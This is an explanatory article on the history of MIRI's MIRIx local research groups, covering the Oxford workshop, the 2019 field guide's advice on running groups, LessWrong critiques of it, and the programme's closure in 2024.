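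This holds because B or its negation could always come next. If each has a 1% chance, the probability of B stays between 1% and 99% until B is proved or disproved, whatever the speaker chooses to reveal. The probabilities also converge to a coherent set. Since the probability of an undecided sentence can't fall to zero, the prior avoids the dogmatism Eisenstat had described in Waterloo.

He later developed a theory of how to form concepts, which Demski set out to popularise in *Condensation*. In 2026 he, Demski and Garrabrant joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating AI alignment research. The team has five members, according to Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, and three of them had organised MIRIx groups more than ten years earlier.

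### The Oxford workshop

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, hosted a very different MIRIx workshop, meant to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. Nearly all of the eight participants FHI named were established researchers. Nick Beckstead, Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, worked at FHI. Katja Grace came from MIRI, Daniel Dewey from a technology programme at the Oxford Martin School, Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Centre for Effective Altruism and Mark Gubrud from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The eighth was Christiano, then at Berkeley, whose paper the Waterloo group read.

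FHI did not date its notice, but the workshop probably took place between May 2014, when MIRI announced the programme, and early 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, thanked a "MIRIxOxford research workshop" for analysing and expanding MIRI's technical agenda in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. This was probably the same event. The survey describes Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI, launched in December 2014, as recently announced.

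FHI reported that the participants produced ideas for technical research, considerations for setting an agenda and comments on topics already on it. The Future of Life Institute wrote its survey partly to suggest topics to potential grant applicants, so the workshop may have influenced their proposals. The survey does not identify which of its questions came from Oxford.

The workshop was closer to a meeting of colleagues and did not fit MIRI's recruiting aims for MIRIx very well, because most of these participants were already well known in the field and one already worked for MIRI.

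### The 15 groups on MIRI's list

When MIRI announced the closure, it still listed 15 groups on the programme's page, but not Waterloo's. Five were in the United States: Cambridge (Massachusetts), Columbus, Fort Collins, Los Angeles and Seattle. Six were in Europe: Cambridge (England), Oxford, Prague, Stockholm, Zagreb and Zurich. The others were in Vancouver, Tel Aviv, Canberra and Kagoshima (Japan).

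MIRI gave the names of people to contact, but no starting dates, meeting schedules or results, so a place on this list does not show that a group was still active. The total is close to the 14 active groups MIRI counted in its review of 2014, but this is weak evidence that the programme stayed the same size, because the list may include groups that had stopped meeting years before. The Oxford entry may not refer to the people who met at FHI, because its contact, Vladimir Mikulik, was not among the eight participants FHI named.

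Accounts written by members are more informative, but they probably give too favourable a picture of the typical group, because people whose group faded after two or three meetings had little reason to write one. Eisenstat's message describes one session and what the members found difficult, but not how many other groups worked at that level or how long they lasted.

At least two of the listed contacts also took part in MIRI's own workshops. Vanessa Kosoy attended the one on logical uncertainty in May 2015, and Alex Mennen, the contact for Los Angeles, was one of MIRI's participants in a workshop for research interns in July 2018. MIRI did not record whether they started out in a MIRIx group or became involved with one later.

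## The 2019 field guide and the closure in 2024

In early 2019 MIRI released a guide to running a small research group, written with MIRIx groups in mind, and reported that several groups were becoming more active. Daniel Hermann was starting one in Irvine, California. A small group in Seattle, with Pasha Kamyshev as its contact, was restarting, and Andrew McKnight and Evan Gaensbauer were looking for more people to join events in Vancouver. Seattle and Vancouver were still on MIRI's list when the programme closed, but Irvine was not.

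MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* covers topics from choosing a question to buying snacks. MIRI based the guide on its own experience of what makes research groups succeed or fail, but did not describe or compare particular groups. MIRI called its advice on group dynamics "half-baked" and told readers to treat it as "true in spirit but false in detail".

### Why MIRI wanted more groups

MIRI compared AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, to moving a solid iron cube one metre on each side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so lifting it would take about 160 people who can each lift 100 pounds, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI thought that too few people were in a position to work on alignment, and that local groups were one of the best ways to let more people do so.

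MIRI also wanted those people to decide for themselves what to think about, and hoped they would do original research and "not just follow directions". This was more ambitious than the recruiting aims of 2014, which MIRI kept on the programme's page. A hundred researchers who share the same mistaken assumption may achieve no more than one, so MIRI wanted the groups to ask different questions from one another and from MIRI.

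Someone deciding whether to start a group is probably one of dozens or hundreds of similar people reasoning in much the same way, as in the traffic problem from agent foundations. MIRI suggested asking which policy would do the most good if all of them followed it. Suppose twenty people in a city would like to join a group. If they all wait for someone else to book a room, there will be no group, and if they all book one, there will be twenty groups with one member each. A better policy might be to look for an existing group first and start one only if there is none.

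### From a question to a write-up

People sometimes asked MIRI how anyone could do real research in an afternoon when even a summer internship felt too short. MIRI thought the question came from picturing research as a long period of study followed by a contribution. There is always more to read, and it is hard to know beforehand how much is enough, so a careful person might never begin. MIRI recommended starting with one's own confusion and reading papers when a question called for it. It proposed these steps, for a group or for someone working alone:

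1. List questions where everyone can see them, especially things you do not know how to do. Half-developed ideas count too. If nobody has a question, assume that you know how to solve the whole problem and explain the solution until you get stuck.
2. Choose the question that seems most interesting. If there are more than three people, consider splitting up and agreeing on a time to meet again.
3. Clarify what you want to know and what you think might be possible. Write down anything that could be relevant, without worrying yet about whether it is true. Then go back and rework the notes into statements that are definitely true or false.
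4. Keep going, using the simplest case that still confuses you. You can follow a tangent as long as everyone is curious about it.
5. If you reach a mathematical result, or even just a precise question, write it up properly. This helps other people, and it often improves your own understanding.

MIRI also described how a meeting might run. Eight people could start at one o'clock by listing their questions. Anyone excited about a topic would propose a group to discuss it, and the groups would talk for 45 minutes. Everyone would then spend a few minutes telling the others what had happened, take a five- or ten-minute break, add new questions to the list and start again. Each cycle takes about an hour, so by five o'clock they could have had three discussions and a meal.

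MIRI said much of its own progress came about in a similar way. Garrabrant's work on the Benford test is a good example. But he had joined MIRI's research staff more than three years before the guide came out, so his success is not independent evidence for its advice.

### Starting small and choosing members

MIRI advised founders to start with only one or two other people and to try doing research together once or a few times. A larger group finds it much harder to agree on a direction, and a pair who already enjoy working together can show newcomers how it is done. MIRI also advised founders to choose times that suited themselves, anywhere from weekly to monthly, because trying to suit everyone can make scheduling impossible. The next step was a larger meeting with three to six new people, not twenty or thirty. Garrabrant and Demski had started in much the same way in Los Angeles.

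MIRI advised each group to formally elect a president at its first large meeting. It expected many presidents to do little, but a group often has several good options and nobody with the standing to choose one. An election gives one person the authority to set the agenda and keep everyone on track.

MIRI suggested that meetings centred on existing material should make up less than half of the total, and ideally less than a third. The 2015 Waterloo meeting, which was mostly about one of Christiano's papers, would have counted towards that limit. MIRI also suggested that groups keep minutes in a permanent place and exchange them with other groups. If many groups had done this publicly, far more would be known about MIRIx.

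MIRI thought organisers usually spent too little on food. It told them to work out what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking, mood and satisfaction would be worth, and to spend that much or ask MIRI to spend it. For example, a group of eight who each valued the afternoon at $50 could justify spending $60. MIRI gave the 15% only as an illustration.

The strictest advice was about membership. MIRI told groups to distinguish people who were welcome at a meeting from full members, and to let known decision-makers turn someone down without giving reasons. Groups could also require several recommendations, an interview or a signed commitment, such as coming to half of all meetings. MIRI thought letting the wrong person wreck the group was worse than the awkwardness of turning someone away.

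New members would then gradually take on more, as students do at a martial arts school. They might give a ten-minute talk at their third meeting and set the agenda at about their fifth. MIRI believed that people become loyal to a group that asks something of them and rewards them for it.

### Transmitters and receivers

MIRI's researchers had found that their conversations went better when only two people did most of the talking at a time. They called the person trying to convey something the transmitter and the person trying to understand it the receiver. The transmitter should aim the explanation at the receiver alone, because an explanation that four or five people can all follow is usually worse.

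For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing conjectures, which are mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Ana, the transmitter, warns the others that she is probably wrong, then says that every case she checks ought to make her more confident. Ben, the receiver, looks for two things she might mean, even though her claim sounds like common sense. He asks whether she should be more confident about the next case or about the conjecture as a whole. Ana had not noticed the difference, and says she means the next case.

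Chloe points out that this doesn't work for birthdays. A 109-year-old woman has many more successes behind her than a nine-year-old girl, but she is less likely to reach her next birthday.

Ben does not drop the idea. He asks Ana why it seemed right, and she answers that if the conjecture is true, every case has to come out the way it did. That is a point about the whole conjecture. Ben writes C on the whiteboard for the conjecture and E for the statement that all the cases checked so far hold. Since C implies E,

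$$P(C\mid E)=\frac{P(C)}{P(E)}$$

P(E) is at most 1, so checking cases that turn out to hold can never make the conjecture less likely. If Ana first gave C a probability of 0.2 and E a probability of 0.5, her probability for C rises to 0.4.

Now that Ana has a definite claim, Ben looks for weaknesses. He asks what would have happened if she had given the conjecture a probability of zero. It would have stayed at zero however many cases she checked. This is the problem with the "dogmatic" priors Eisenstat discussed in Waterloo, and the three can add to their list the question of which starting probabilities avoid it.

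Ben held back his criticism at first because MIRI thought attacking a half-formed idea makes it harder for the transmitter to think. The receiver should first help uncover the intuition behind the idea, even if the idea as stated has a fatal flaw. Once there is a firm proposal, anyone can try to break it. Listeners like Chloe should watch for misunderstandings and speak only occasionally, probably saying less than 10% of the words, though one of them may take over as transmitter or receiver. Ana could have declined Ben's questions if they led away from what interested her.

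### What critics thought

In December 2019, Kaj Sotala's *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice?* quoted MIRI's advice and asked LessWrong readers when it applies. Sotala also quoted the LessWrong user TurnTrout, who thought it reasonable to begin by ignoring existing work in a field as young as AI alignment, but not in physics or abstract algebra. Sotala added that someone who invents their own physics without studying real physics just becomes a crank. But a field's age did not seem to Sotala to be the whole answer, because philosophy is old and original thinking still seems useful there.

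One commenter said they disagreed with the advice "almost always, including for AI alignment". The commenter argued that people should find and read the existing research as soon as they have a question, because working everything out from first principles takes a lot of time and is hardly ever worthwhile. The commenter did agree with MIRI that nobody needs to finish a syllabus before thinking about important questions, and that working things out alone gives a better sense of why other approaches fail, so they disagreed mainly about how soon to start reading.

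Vanessa Kosoy, a contact for one of the MIRIx groups, proposed that researchers first think about a problem themselves, then read everything others have done on it, and then combine the two. She suggested they spend longer on their own attempt if few people have worked on the problem, and start reading when they feel stuck. Another commenter had once spent a winter break looking for a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The attempt failed, but it made the theory much easier to understand later.

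Jan Kulveit agreed with Kosoy and thought people around LessWrong and AI safety sometimes skipped the reading or gave up when it was hard. He warned that if they also failed to connect their ideas with other people's, they could create a "strange and insular culture" whose members took partial credit for discoveries outsiders already knew.

Kosoy's version seems the best of these, and it fits what happened in Los Angeles. Reading Demski's 2012 proposal first would have saved Garrabrant some work, but there was little else on the subject to read. MIRI's advice is riskier for beginners working on a question that other fields have already studied, because they may not know enough to recognise an old idea. Writing up results and exchanging minutes would help only if someone who knew the literature read them.

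LessWrong users also assessed the guide in the site's later review of 2019 posts. One called it "a truly excellent guide to discovering new ideas together", and complained mainly that MIRI had made it seem relevant only to alignment when it could help any serious intellectual community. Another liked the account of transmitters and receivers but mildly objected to the emphasis on curiosity, because there are ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment. These reviewers judged the advice as readers, without comparing groups that followed it with groups that did not.

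These discussions gave the membership rules too little scrutiny. Founders who choose people by instinct may choose people like themselves, which would work against MIRI's aim of bringing in people who think differently. If they give no reasons, nobody can tell whether they have been unfair. MIRI answered that a formal process makes rejection feel fairer, and that a group with a clear way of working lets newcomers judge for themselves whether they fit. Visitors could also come to meetings without joining. This is a reasonable defence of having some standards, since one disruptive person can ruin a group of six. But a process that feels fair may still be unfair, and a group that reads little and admits only people who suit it is especially likely to become insular in the way Kulveit described.

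### The closure

By May 2024, MIRI had posted a notice on the programme's page that MIRIx "has been discontinued as of 2024". In the notice, MIRI thanked past organisers and participants but gave no reason for the closure.

In a strategy update that January, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic about alignment researchers succeeding in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Policymakers and the public had also taken the risk of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In a note to the update, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

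The update also shows that MIRI had stopped trying to expand its agent foundations team by 2021, well before it closed MIRIx. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it operate independently and raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. The process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

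A newsletter reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support research that could be done during the pause. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He still thought it was good that agent foundations work existed.

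MIRI has not said that any of this led it to close MIRIx, but a connection seems likely. Two of the programme's three stated purposes were to find people for MIRI's workshops and people to hire, and MIRI was no longer trying to expand the team that most needed such people. Other possible reasons are that few groups were still asking for money, or that nobody at MIRI had time to run the programme.

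Other organisations now support small groups and newcomers. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, helps start and support university AI safety groups. BlueDot's small grants also cover events and community building, as described in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. For agent foundations, Dovetail advertised ten-week fellowships in 2025 for a group of roughly four to six people, open to enthusiastic undergraduates. In the same field, AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered up to 30 people a free month of study near Prague in spring 2026, with Demski among the mentors.
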